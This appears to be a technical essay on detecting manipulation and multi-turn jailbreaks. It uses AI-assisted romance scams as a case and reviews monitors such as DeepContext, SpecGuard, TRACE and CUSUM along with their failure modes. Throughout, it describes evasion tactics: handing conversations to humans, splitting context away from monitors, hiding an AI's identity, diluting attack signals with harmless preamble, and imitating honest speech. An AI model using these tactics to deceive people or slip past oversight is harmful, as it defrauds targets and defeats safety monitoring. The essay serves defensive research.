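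The manipulator's software can decide how much of a conversation the AI's provider receives at once. In the seven-day trial, the AI partner's software built a new prompt each morning from a persona, the day's agenda, summaries of earlier days and the last 20 messages. OpenAI's model wrote the summaries and Anthropic's handled the conversation. By the last day, a monitor that read only the current prompt would have had most of the week only as summaries supplied by the party it was meant to check. The prompt also contained an instruction, hidden from participants, to conceal that the partner was an AI. Games and fiction use similar instructions, so this would justify a closer look but would not prove fraud.

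Scam workers leave even smaller traces when they use a chatbot to translate or polish one reply. Thirty of 34 insiders told Gressel and colleagues that operators were instructed to reach ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. A provider may have to link many such fragments before a pattern appears. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a cluster of accounts, apparently from Cambodia, that translated and generated short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English, any one of which would have been weak evidence of a scam. OpenAI banned the accounts because their activity was consistent with a romance and investment scam, and Meta found related activity on its own platform.

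Anthropic has a team that investigates misuse in depth, and its cases include a romance-scam bot (Anthropic, 2025). These investigations expose more private conversation to review than a single-message filter does, and a manipulator can try to keep their conversations from being linked by opening new accounts.

### When a person takes over from the AI

Romance-baiting organisations already pass a target from junior workers to senior staff before the extraction stage. If an AI system replaced the junior workers, its provider couldn't observe the switch from trust-building to extraction, because that would happen after the handover. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told Greenberg that this "completely bypasses any vendor safeguards".

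Suppose an AI system sends the six budgeting tips and a person then sends turns 7 and 8 from a phone. The provider's record ends at turn 6, where the history-based score is still 0.02, the same as an honest adviser's. The whole conversation still meets Mishra and colleagues' definition, but the part that the provider holds is harmless. Other parties hold different parts:

| Party | Trust phase | Switch | Payment |
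|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Yes | No | No |
| Encrypted messaging service | No | No | No |
| Target's bank | No | No | Yes |
| Target | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Gressel and colleagues recommend that monitors look for rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. If the conversation is handed over before money comes up, the provider has only the intimate part, so such a monitor would have to run somewhere else.

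However, "completely" is probably too strong. The provider still has the operator's instructions, and it may notice one persona courting dozens of people at once. Senior staff who don't speak the target's language may also use a chatbot to translate their messages, and its provider would then see the switch to manipulation but not the trust-building before it. Gressel and colleagues didn't test a detector on this kind of evidence, so it is unknown how often it would expose a fraud. The full conversation is on the target's device, where a monitor could check the messages from before and after the handover if the target agreed to run one.

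## How monitors that read the whole conversation work

A monitor on the target's device could read every message, then would have to turn them into a decision. It could reduce the conversation to a few hand-picked measurements, use a neural network that learns what to remember, check recorded facts against written rules, or have a language model judge the transcript. Developers have built these monitors mainly to catch jailbreaks, so a defender worried about trust-building needs to know whether the data used to train or test them include any speaker who is accurate at first and later makes a false claim.

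### Measuring drift, disclosure and refusals

Mishra and colleagues, who defined conversational risk accumulation, calculate three scores after each turn. *Temporal Context Awareness*, a 2025 proposal and an early version of this approach, also tracked drift in meaning, along with the consistency of a user's intentions from turn to turn. Its evaluation was preliminary and used simulated attacks.

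Semantic drift is the distance between the conversation and its opening. A small language model converts the user's opening intent and a summary of the conversation so far into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that come out similar for texts with similar meanings. If e₀ and eₜ are the two embeddings, the drift at turn t is

D = 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ).

The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, −1 when they point in opposite directions and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. D therefore runs from 0 to 2, and the framework halves it to get a score between 0 and 1.

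The disclosure score measures how much sensitive information the assistant has given away. Software picks out the people, organisations and places in the assistant's replies and records which of their attributes the replies have revealed. Each attribute carries a weight, from 0.05 for public information to 0.35 for restricted information. The score is

I = Σ wₖ·aₖ² / Σ Wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight revealed so far about entity k, Wₖ is the most that could be revealed about it, and aₖ is the share of its attributes revealed. Squaring aₖ makes the score climb steeply as a profile nears completion. If one person has six equally sensitive attributes, revealing three gives 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125, and revealing five gives 0.58.

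The refusal score rises when an assistant that used to refuse starts to give way. A classifier marks each reply as a refusal or not, and the software fits a straight line through the marks in a window of six turns. If m is the slope of that line, the score is

R = 1 / (1 + e^(κm)),

where κ sets how strongly the score reacts. A falling refusal rate makes m negative and pushes R above 0.5. A flat rate gives exactly 0.5, whether the assistant has refused every time or never.

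The framework takes a weighted average of the three scores and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold. With invented weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, two conversations could score as follows.

| Conversation | Drift | Disclosure | Refusals | Total | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user moves from planning a street party to compiling a neighbour's address and daily routine | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.67 | Yes |
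| The budgeting adviser talks to an AI assistant | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | No |

The street-party total is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.67. The topic has changed, the replies have built a profile of one person, and the assistant has stopped refusing. The drift score of 0.7 is somewhat high, because two unrelated texts usually score about 0.5 after halving, but the total would still be 0.59 with a drift score of 0.5.

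The budgeting conversation scores 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. It is about household money throughout, so it hardly drifts. The assistant reveals little and never refuses. More than half the score comes from the flat refusal trend, which adds 0.15 to any conversation without refusals. The framework's default weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, with a warning at 0.45, lead to the same two verdicts.

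Changing the weights or the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. An honest adviser who gives the same six tips and then recommends an insured account would also score about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, so any setting that flagged the dishonest adviser would also flag this one. The two conversations differ in whether the claim about the product is supported. None of the three scores measures that, so a monitor for trust-building needs another signal that does.

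Adding that signal to the sum may not be enough. Suppose a fourth score is 1 when an important claim lacks support and 0 otherwise. If it has a weight of 0.3 and the other weights shrink in proportion, the budgeting conversation scores 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.475 and still goes undetected. With a weight of 0.4, it scores 0.55 and triggers the alarm, while the honest adviser scores 0.15. An unsupported claim attached to a large request may need its own alarm, because averaging it with three low scores can hide it. Checking whether a claim has support is a separate task that usually requires sources outside the conversation.

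The disclosure and refusal scores also fit only conversations in which the assistant is the target, since both depend on the assistant's replies. If an AI system were the manipulator, as in the seven-day trial, the scores would describe the manipulator's messages, and a willing manipulator would have nothing to refuse.

### How well the weighted sum worked

Mishra and colleagues tested the sum on the 240 template conversations described earlier, part of a set of 1,200. In the harmful half, the user split a forbidden request into parts, wore down the assistant's refusals or collected facts about a person. The sum's AUROC was 0.598, not far above chance. At a threshold chosen to catch 90 per cent of harmful conversations, it also flagged 67 per cent of the harmless ones.

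The AUROC varied widely around that average, depending on the attack. It was 0.985 for split requests and 1 for worn-down refusals. For collected facts it was only 0.159, which means that the harmless conversations usually scored higher than the attacks. Many of these harmless conversations were about famous people such as Marie Curie, and the software recognised their names more often than the names of the invented targets. The disclosure score depended on the number of recognisable names, when it should have depended on how private the information was.

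The refusal score relied on a list of keywords. When the researchers compared it with labels from Llama Guard 3 on 200 turns, the two agreed 11.5 per cent of the time, which was no better than chance. Some disagreement was expected because Llama Guard judges safety rather than refusal, but the comparison gives no reason to trust the keywords.

A later test set included attacks that resemble the budgeting conversation more closely. In one type, the user gradually gets the assistant to play a character and then asks for harmful content in that role, without leaving the topic. The sum's AUROC on these attacks was 0.27. In another type, the user hides a harmful request among long, harmless questions, and the sum's AUROC was 0.26. Searching for better weights raised the overall AUROC on this set from 0.52 to 0.78, but the best combination put 95 per cent of the weight on refusals and none on drift.

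Mishra and colleagues now use the sum only to diagnose which signals are active. They have otherwise replaced it with a small recurrent network, a neural network that processes turns in order and updates a running memory after each one. At each turn, the network receives the three scores and five other figures, including the length of the reply, the number of newly mentioned entities and the score from an ordinary single-message filter. Unlike a fixed sum, it can learn that a little drift matters more when disclosure is also rising.

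The learned model's AUROC was 0.993 on the original conversations but fell to 0.829 when the researchers reworded the templates with a language model, so the learned model had partly learned the templates' wording. A version they trained to ignore the type of attack scored 0.919 on both sets. The standard model scored 0.86 on the role-playing attacks, even though those attacks lacked drift.

The network itself takes 0.2 milliseconds to process an eight-turn conversation on an ordinary processor. Calculating its inputs takes longer, at 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation and 1.7 seconds per turn in a 128-turn one, because the software recalculates the scores over the whole conversation each time. A monitor for weeks of messages would have to store intermediate results.

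None of the attack types involves a speaker who gives accurate information and then makes a false claim. The hidden requests come closest in structure, since most of the surrounding turns are harmless. But those turns are there to distract the monitor and don't give the assistant evidence that the user is reliable.

### A learned memory of the conversation

A monitor can also learn directly from the messages instead of relying on hand-picked measurements. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe a recurrent monitor of this kind in *DeepContext*. A fine-tuned version of BERT, an older and fairly small language model, converts each user message into an embedding that emphasises words relevant to jailbreaks. The recurrent network then combines this embedding with its memory of the earlier messages.

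The memory is a list of 2,048 numbers in each of three layers. At turn t, each number is updated as

hₜ = (1 − z)·hₜ₋₁ + z·h̃ₜ,

where hₜ₋₁ is the old value, h̃ₜ is a new value that the network proposes after processing the latest message, and z is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the old value to replace. Suppose a suspicious message has set one of these numbers to 0.8, and each of the next six messages proposes 0 with z at 0.1. The number then falls to 0.8 × 0.9⁶, or about 0.43, so a trace of the suspicious message remains. The network calculates z afresh for every message and every number, and training determines which traces last.

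A final classifier estimates the probability of harm from the memory and the latest message's embedding. Using the embedding directly lets it catch a blatant request even when the earlier conversation was innocent.

Albrethsen and colleagues report their results as F1 scores. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged conversations that really are manipulative:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

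The detector in the first section's example, with 150 correct flags and 30 false ones, has a recall of 0.75, a precision of 150 / 180, or 0.83, and an F1 of 0.79. If the test had included 10,000 harmless conversations instead of 1,000, the same error rates would have lowered the detector's precision to 0.33 and its F1 to 0.46. F1 scores from tests with different proportions of harmless conversations therefore can't be compared directly.

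DeepContext had an F1 of 0.84 on a test of 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations, with a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.86. This means it wrongly flagged about 3.5 per cent of the harmless conversations. Two open filters, Llama Prompt Guard 2 and Granite Guardian 3.3, each had an F1 of 0.67 and missed more attacks, with recalls of 0.60 and 0.57.

Albrethsen and colleagues also found that giving an ordinary filter more of the conversation doesn't necessarily help. They tested four language models as filters, first on the whole conversation and then on only the last five turns. With the shorter input, Llama Guard 4's F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.51 and GPT-5 Nano's from 0.58 to 0.65. Granite Guardian's changed only slightly, and Qwen3Guard's didn't change. The researchers suggest that a long harmless preamble dilutes the signs of an attack. If so, a trust phase could protect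 a manipulator even from a monitor that receives every message. Restricting the monitor to the last five turns would reduce this effect, but an attacker could then spread the attack over six or more turns.

DeepContext takes 19 milliseconds per turn on a graphics processor, where it uses about 2 gigabytes of memory, and 474 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. In the same test, Granite Guardian took 125 milliseconds and Llama Prompt Guard 2 took 4 milliseconds. DeepContext doesn't have to process old messages again because it keeps a memory of the conversation from one turn to the next.

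The training set contains 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious. The published sources account for only about 39 per cent of the conversations and include jailbreaks, attempts to plant instructions in emails, ordinary chats and dialogue from film scripts. The attacks in the test set are also jailbreaks. Neither description suggests that the data include accurate advice followed by a false claim, so the network had no known examples from which to learn that pattern, although most of the training data are undisclosed. All four researchers list addresses at Highflame, the company developing the monitor, so the comparison with rival products isn't independent.

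### Attention across turns

A design based on attention can return to the original wording of a conversation, whereas a recurrent network keeps only a compressed version of what it has read. Attention compares pieces of text with one another and gives more weight to the ones that matter for the task. Comparing every pair of words in a long conversation takes a lot of computation, because doubling the length quadruples the number of pairs.

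*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reduces this computation by working at two levels. An encoder processes each message separately and produces one embedding that summarizes the message and one for each token (a word or part of a word). A second network then compares the summaries to find patterns, such as a user returning to a request that the assistant had refused. It can also look up individual tokens in any message when the summaries lack enough detail.

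The model accepts up to 24 messages of 256 tokens each, or 6,144 tokens in total. Full attention would compare about 37.7 million pairs of tokens in each layer. Processing the messages separately reduces this to 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million. The second network adds relatively few comparisons.

When a conversation is longer than 24 messages, the model keeps only the most recent ones. The budgeting conversation has 16 messages, so it would fit. The simulated romance-baiting dialogues of Gressel and colleagues had 30 to 50 turns a day, so the model's input would cover less than a day. By the time a fraudster asked for money, the input would no longer include the start of the relationship.

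Hu and colleagues trained the model on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks, and tested it on 14,038 others. It caught 92.1 per cent of the jailbreaks and flagged 2.8 per cent of the harmless conversations, for an F1 of 0.94. Claude Opus 4.7, since superseded, caught 78.3 per cent of the jailbreaks and flagged 5.8 per cent of the harmless conversations when used as a detector. The new model had an advantage because its training data included harmless conversations from four of the collections that also supplied the test set, although the researchers removed overlapping conversations.

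They then removed parts of the model to find out what each contributed.

| Version | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Compares message summaries only | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Looks up individual tokens only | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Averages the message summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |

Averaging gives every message equal weight, so one harmful message among many harmless ones barely changes the result. Comparing summaries catches most of the attacks that averaging misses, but it produces false alarms on harmless step-by-step instructions, which have a similar structure. Looking up the wording eliminates many of those false alarms, but it wouldn't help with a trust phase, which can match honest advice word for word.

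The training data include some attacks with a long harmless opening. In 4,986 conversations, the user starts on a harmless topic and moves gradually towards a harmful request. Another 903, just under 2 per cent of the jailbreaks, insert a single adversarial message late in an otherwise harmless conversation. These 903 resemble the switch in the budgeting conversation more closely than anything in the DeepContext description does. In both groups, however, the user wants the assistant to produce harmful content, and Hu and colleagues label a conversation as a jailbreak only if an assistant's message contains it. A conversation in which the assistant repeated the claim about the Harbour Plan would probably not qualify, since the claim is harmful only if it's false.

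Developers at the security company Zscaler set the model up to classify complete conversations. It can also score a conversation turn by turn, but its published recall doesn't show how soon it would have flagged a conversation.

### Written rules about the order of events

The learned models give a probability but no reason that a moderator can check. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead specifies forbidden sequences of events in advance, and its monitor has no trained parameters.

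SpecGuard first checks each user message and reply to determine which of 15 facts hold at that turn. It uses 52 text matchers, which look for things such as a dangerous subject, a request for steps or a technical parameter, and six more that look for links between messages. Six of the facts are about the user, such as whether the user states a harmful objective or asks the assistant to continue. Seven describe the reply, such as whether it gives a procedure or effectively refuses. The other two record whether a harmful objective from earlier is still relevant.

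Ten rules then specify which combinations of facts are violations. Four apply within a single turn and six across two adjacent turns. The researchers write them in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. One of them has the form

F(harmful objective ∧ X(request to continue ∧ useful answer)).

F means "at some turn", X means "at the next turn" and ∧ means "and". A conversation breaks the rule if the user states a harmful objective at some turn and at the next turn asks the assistant to continue, and the assistant gives a substantive, specific answer without refusing.

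To check the rule, software only has to track which of three states the conversation is in. Suppose a user says in turn 3 that they want to get into a neighbour's email account, and the assistant refuses. The software moves from "waiting" to "objective stated". If the user writes "go on" in turn 4 and the assistant drafts instructions, the software moves to "violation". If the assistant refuses again, the software returns to "waiting", unless the user has restated the objective. In live use, SpecGuard holds each reply until it has checked the rules, so it can block the instructions before the user sees them.

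Li and colleagues tested SpecGuard on two collections of conversations, one of which has Chinese and English versions. They compared it with four open filters.

| Data | SpecGuard recall | SpecGuard false positive rate | SpecGuard F1 | F1 with same-turn rules only | Best rival F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.759 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% | 0.942 | 0.899 | 0.652 |
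| SafeMTData, English | 90.7% | 3.6% | 0.939 | 0.877 | 0.717 |

The rival filters scored each turn separately, so their results don't show how they would perform with the conversation's history. SpecGuard beat them by a wide margin even without its rules for adjacent turns, which raised F1 by only 0.006 on the Chinese data and 0.062 on SafeMTData. Most of its lead therefore seems to come from how it describes a single exchange, especially from checking whether the assistant actually helped, rather than from connecting turns.

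Processing averaged 13.8 milliseconds per turn on a laptop-class processor without a graphics card. The researchers ran four processes in parallel, so a single process would need roughly 55 milliseconds per turn.

Each alarm lists the broken rule, the turns involved and the text behind each fact. In a check of 5,000 randomly generated sequences of facts, the researchers reproduced all 1,652 explanations that SpecGuard gave for its alarms. This confirms that the software applies its rules correctly, but not that the text matchers identify the right facts. An attacker who words a request in an unexpected way could still get past the matchers.

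Li and colleagues wrote the matchers using jailbreaks, refusals and harmless chats from three public collections. SafeDialBench labels a conversation positive when the assistant violates a safety policy. SafeMTData labels every conversation from one automated attack method positive, even if the assistant refuses at the end. Neither label indicates whether a speaker makes accurate statements first and false ones later.

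None of the 15 facts covers an unsupported claim, so the budgeting conversation would break no rule. The adviser never states a harmful objective, and the assistant never supplies a harmful procedure. But the notation could express the missing rule easily:

F(unsupported claim ∧ X(request to act on the claim ∧ assistant agrees)).

Turn 7 of the budgeting conversation satisfies the first part of the rule, and turn 8 satisfies the rest. The rule doesn't depend on the six tips, so a longer trust phase wouldn't weaken it. A manipulator could avoid it by talking about something else for one turn, unless the monitor also recorded that an earlier unsupported claim was still relevant. Deciding whether a claim is unsupported is the difficult part, because a text matcher can't do it just by recognising words.

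### Language models as judges

A language model can judge claims and intentions that are hard to reduce to a list of facts. The simplest approach is to give it the transcript and ask whether the conversation is harmful. GPT-4o-mini achieved a perfect result this way on Mishra and colleagues' template conversations, but other tests have been much harder for such judges.

Hu and colleagues asked the open model Llama 3.3 70B three questions about each conversation: what the user really wants, how much harm could result and whether the user is following a known jailbreak tactic. When one positive answer was enough to raise an alarm, the model caught 47.1 per cent of the jailbreaks and flagged 5.8 per cent of the harmless conversations. When two of the three answers had to be positive, it caught 37.0 per cent and flagged 3.2 per cent. Even with several questions, the model failed to recognise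 most of the attacks under either rule.

Mishra and colleagues argue that judges of this kind cost too much to use widely, but their own figures make that argument look weak. They estimate that GPT-4o-mini costs about $0.0003 per conversation, or $300 per million. Even if the judge reassessed an eight-turn conversation after every turn, a million conversations would cost at most about $2,400. The delay of one to three seconds and the need to send private conversations to another company are better objections.

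Miah and colleagues avoid a separate judge by training the assistant to assess the conversation before it answers. Their method, TRACE, has the assistant produce a hidden assessment in a fixed order:

1. It lists any of the eleven manipulation cues that it finds and identifies the turns in which they occur.
2. It makes the strongest case that the user's intentions are harmless and rates how plausible that is from 1 to 10.
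3. It makes the strongest case that the user is attempting a jailbreak and rates that from 1 to 10 as well.
4. It gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5.
5. It answers fully if the score is 1 or 2, gives limited help if it is 3, and declines or redirects if it is 4 or 5.

The two plausibility ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so both can be moderate when the evidence is unclear. Miah and colleagues require both cases because a model may otherwise settle on a verdict immediately and use its reasoning only to justify it. It might refuse because a topic is sensitive, or comply because an attack is politely worded. Their plot of the ratings against the assistant's actions shows that the actions are consistent with the ratings, but not that arguing both cases improved the decisions.

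The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate assessments that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written for 12,500 prefixes. In the second, it generated eight attempts for each of 5,700 prefixes and was rewarded for an accurate risk score, the right cues and an answer consistent with the correct action. The penalty for underestimating the risk by one point was twice the penalty for overestimating it by the same amount.

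TRACE changes what the assistant does, so Miah and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded rather than how often the assistant detected them. Across seven attack methods, the average success rate was 74.9 per cent against the original model and 14.5 per cent with TRACE. With the best rival defence, the rate was 31.4 per cent, but the model fully answered only 53.1 per cent of harmless questions that sound sensitive. With TRACE, it fully answered 93.3 per cent, about the same as the original model. These figures can't be compared with the F1 scores of DeepContext or SpecGuard, because an attack can fail even when the assistant hasn't recognised it.

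The hidden assessment averaged 251 tokens per turn in harmless conversations and 521 in attacks, and the user has to wait while the assistant generates it. An attacker who knows the assessment's format could also try to influence what the assistant writes there.

In the attack conversations, the assistant found at least one cue in 4 per cent of first turns and 85 per cent of seventh turns. That rise fits attacks that grow steadily more suspicious. In every attack conversation in the training set, the attacker tries to extract harmful content, and none involves convincing the assistant of a false claim after a series of true ones. The "rapport-building" cue doesn't cover a record of accurate advice, so the first six budgeting tips should produce no cues.

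Even so, arguing both cases is a better way to detect trust-building than measuring drift. After turn 8 of the budgeting conversation, the harmless case is that the adviser believes in the Harbour Plan and wants to help. The harmful case is that the adviser gave six tips that were easy to check, made a claim that wasn't easy to check, and then asked for money. Writing out the harmful case would draw the assistant's attention to the claim's lack of support.

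TRACE's scoring instructions would probably still lead the assistant to comply. To give a score of 4, the assistant has to decide that a natural, helpful answer would require producing harmful content, and agreeing to move £2,000 produces none. A defender could adapt the method by having the assistant judge instead whether it would have to rely on an unsupported claim. The assistant would then need training examples in which accurate advisers make unsupported claims, and others in which equally accurate advisers make well-supported ones.

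## When to raise the alarm and how to test a monitor

After each message, whoever runs a monitor has to use its scores to decide whether to interrupt or keep reading. Waiting provides more evidence, but the target may act in the meantime. With the invented scores used earlier, the budgeting conversation scores 0.50 after the claim about the Harbour Plan at turn 7 and 0.80 after the request for £2,000 at turn 8. If those scores are accurate probabilities, an alarm has a 50% chance of being wrong at turn 7 and a 20% chance at turn 8. The later alarm helps only if it reaches the target before the transfer.

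Raising the alarm earlier can mean flagging more harmless conversations. Mishra and colleagues trained two versions of their recurrent network, CRA-Net, and set each threshold to catch 90 per cent of attacks in a validation set of eight-turn conversations. The standard version raised the alarm with an average of 1.8 turns left and flagged 0.8 per cent of harmless conversations. The version trained to ignore the type of attack raised it with an average of 3.7 turns left, but flagged 29.2 per cent of harmless conversations.

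### Adding up evidence without crediting good conduct

Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. Observations switch from one distribution to another at an unknown time, and a rule must detect the change as fast as possible while rarely raising a false alarm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) describes the problem this way and applies it to false statements by language models. The classic rule is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954.

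CUSUM needs a number for the evidence in each turn. A suitable one is the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the message is from a manipulator who has made the switch, divided by how probable it is from an honest speaker. Evidence of +1.2 means that the message is about 3.3 times as likely to come from the manipulator, and −0.5 means that it is about 1.6 times as likely to come from the honest speaker. If xₜ is the evidence at turn t, the test computes

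Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + xₜ), starting from G₀ = 0,

and raises an alarm when Gₜ reaches a threshold. In the following example the threshold is 2.5, and a manipulator behaves well for three turns before the switch.

| Turn | Evidence | Plain running total | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | +1.2 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | +1.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

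The running total ends at 1.2, too low to raise the alarm. CUSUM never falls below zero, so it reaches 2.7 and raises the alarm at turn 5.

A running total measures the evidence that the speaker has been openly manipulative since the first message, so three good turns do count against that. CUSUM instead measures the evidence that manipulation began at some point, whichever point fits best. Its value is the largest total that any choice of starting turn gives, or zero if every such total is negative.

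A longer trust phase widens the gap between the running total and CUSUM. After 30 good turns, the running total is −15. If the manipulator then sends one message scoring +1.2, followed by messages scoring +1.5 each, the running total reaches 2.5 only at the twelfth manipulative message, while CUSUM reaches it at the second. A long trust phase therefore weakens any monitor that lets past good conduct offset later warning signs.

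CUSUM also estimates when the switch happened. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which uses the test to find text that an attacker has added to a prompt, takes the last reset before the alarm as the point of change. In the table, CUSUM was last at zero at turn 3, so the estimated switch is at turn 4, and a moderator can start reading there.

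### What the threshold costs

The threshold of 2.5 keeps the example short, but it is too low for real use. If the evidence figures are accurate, a CUSUM threshold of h guarantees an average of at least eʰ turns between false alarms. That minimum is only about 12 turns for a threshold of 2.5, compared with about 1,100 for a threshold of 7.

The higher threshold also delays correct alarms. Evidence after the switch averages 1.35 a turn in the example, so the test takes two turns to reach 2.5 and six to reach 7. The delay grows in proportion to the threshold while the time between false alarms grows exponentially, so a higher threshold is worth the delay in a long conversation. But in the budgeting conversation, the request for money comes one turn after the false claim, so an alarm six turns after the switch would be useless.

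A better stopping rule can't shorten this delay much. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* points to lower bounds on the delay that no detector can beat, and CUSUM approaches them as false alarms become rarer. Stronger evidence per message does shorten the delay. If each message after the switch were worth +4, the test would reach a threshold of 7 in two turns. A monitor may get evidence that strong by checking whether the guarantee on the Harbour Plan exists, but probably not by measuring only the message's tone.

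The test also depends on how the scores behave in harmless conversations. *SafeDream* (2026), a detector for jailbreaks spread over several turns, converts each turn's risk score into log-odds and subtracts the average for harmless conversations before adding it to the sum. Subtracting exactly the average leaves a harmless turn as likely to raise the sum as to lower it. Because the sum can't go below zero, it then tends to drift upwards, although the paper's description assumes that it stays near zero. If each harmless turn scores 1 above or 1 below the average with equal probability, the sum takes 110 turns on average to reach a threshold of 10. An honest courtship as long as the simulated romance-baiting dialogues of Gressel and colleagues, which ran to at least 210 turns, would probably set off the alarm. Subtracting somewhat more than the average makes false alarms much rarer but slows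 the response to a real attack.

CUSUM fails altogether when the scores don't rise during attacks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, ran a CUSUM monitor on 6,000 conversations. It flagged a smaller share of those that ended in a successful jailbreak (12.1 per cent) than of the rest (15.1 per cent).

### What no monitor can see before the switch

Suppose a manipulator imitates an honest speaker perfectly during the trust phase, so that every possible opening is equally probable from either. The likelihood ratio for each message is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so evidence never accumulates. Any rule a monitor applies to the trust phase will flag the same share of manipulators as of honest speakers. A monitor that catches 10 per cent of manipulators at turn 6 will also flag 10 per cent of honest speakers then, and its AUROC will be 0.5. A larger model or more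 training data can't change this, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two groups.

The limit applies only to the information that the manipulator imitates. A monitor could detect an adviser who sends the same six tips to fifty listeners from one account, even if each conversation looks honest. Most manipulators also imitate imperfectly. A romance-baiting worker who hurries a target onto an encrypted app in the first few days already behaves differently from most honest people. But a defender can't count on such mistakes, and anyone who claims that a monitor detects trust-building before the switch should have to show which difference it relies on.

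After the switch, the limit no longer protects the manipulator. Honest advisers sometimes make unsupported claims, but much less often than someone whose plan requires one, so the switch itself can give a monitor its first real evidence.

### Why early prediction is still possible

One experiment seems to contradict this. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, predicted the outcome of multi-turn attacks from their opening turns. A Llama 3.1 model made 7,525 attacks on four assistants, one of them a copy of the same model. The attacks lasted at most eight turns and used Crescendo, a method that escalates gradually by building each message on the assistant's last reply. Another model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

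Ozmen and Majumdar converted every message into an embedding and treated each conversation as a path through the embedding space. They measured features such as the path's length and its longest steady movement in one direction, then trained a simple classifier on these features to tell successful attacks from failed ones. They compared the classifier with Llama Guard 4, a safety filter, on conversations of at least six turns.

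| Opening turns available | AUROC, path features | AUROC, Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The prediction is weak but above chance after only two turns. At its default threshold, the classifier used those two turns to flag 59 per cent of the attacks that later succeeded and about 38 per cent of those that later failed. Unlike the two-turn figure, the six-turn figure may be based partly on harmful replies, because some of the attacks may have succeeded at turn 6.

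This result is compatible with the imitation limit, which is about telling a manipulator from an honest speaker. Ozmen and Majumdar's data contain no honest speakers, since every conversation is an attack by the same program with the same method. Their conclusion that a monitor could flag jailbreaks in progress from the first four turns therefore goes beyond what they tested. The comparison with Llama Guard 4 is also weaker evidence against that model than it seems, because a perfect detector of attacks would give both groups the same high score and have an AUROC of 0.5.

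A classifier may be able to predict an attack's success for reasons unrelated to the attacker's disguise. The path features include the assistant's replies, and an assistant that is already giving detailed answers at turn 2 may be more likely to give way at turn 7. The four assistants' overall rates of giving way also ranged from 48 to 81 per cent, so a classifier that recognised one model's style of reply could do better than chance. Such early warning might help an operator identify an assistant that is about to fail, but it doesn't show that the budgeting adviser's first two tips differ from an honest person's.

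Crescendo attackers don't imitate honest speakers perfectly either, because they start steering towards the forbidden request early. A classifier might well detect them among harmless conversations without violating the limit. Ozmen and Majumdar list other attack methods as untested, and a manipulator who gives honest advice for six turns has no reason to steer the conversation in the same way.

### Measuring how early an alarm comes

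Recall counts an alarm as a success even if it comes after the money is gone, so a test also needs to measure timeliness. Hu and colleagues define the alarm time as the first turn at which the monitor's score for the conversation so far reaches the threshold, or infinity if it never does. This definition doesn't specify how much to penalize a monitor for a delay.

Research on the early detection of online grooming faces the same question, because an offender there also builds a child's trust before causing harm. Two measures suit it. The early risk detection error gives each conversation a cost and averages the costs. A missed case costs 1, a false alarm costs a fixed amount that the tester chooses, and correct silence costs nothing. A correct alarm after k messages costs

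1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − o)),

which is close to 0 for early alarms, one half when k equals o, and close to 1 for late ones. The tester chooses o to reflect how soon an alarm has to come.

Latency-weighted F1 multiplies the ordinary F1 score by 1 minus a penalty for delay. For an alarm at message k the penalty is

2 / (1 + e^(−p(k − 1))) − 1,

where p sets how fast it grows. An alarm at the first message has no penalty. The measure takes the median penalty over the conversations that the monitor correctly flagged.

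Both measures count from the start of the conversation, which is a problem when a trust phase comes first. The table compares two monitors that each raise the alarm one message after the switch, with o = 10, p = 0.1 and F1 = 0.90.

| Length of trust phase | Alarm at message | Early risk cost | Weighted F1, from the start | Weighted F1, from the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 messages | 8 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
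| 30 messages | 32 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.86 |

The monitors react equally fast, but the one facing the longer trust phase gets the same early risk penalty as a monitor that never raised the alarm. Counting from the start of the conversation also rewards a monitor for guessing during the trust phase, when a perfect imitator can't be told apart from an honest speaker. For this pattern, the count should start at the switch to manipulation, and an alarm before the switch should earn credit only if the monitor flags honest conversations less often at the same point.

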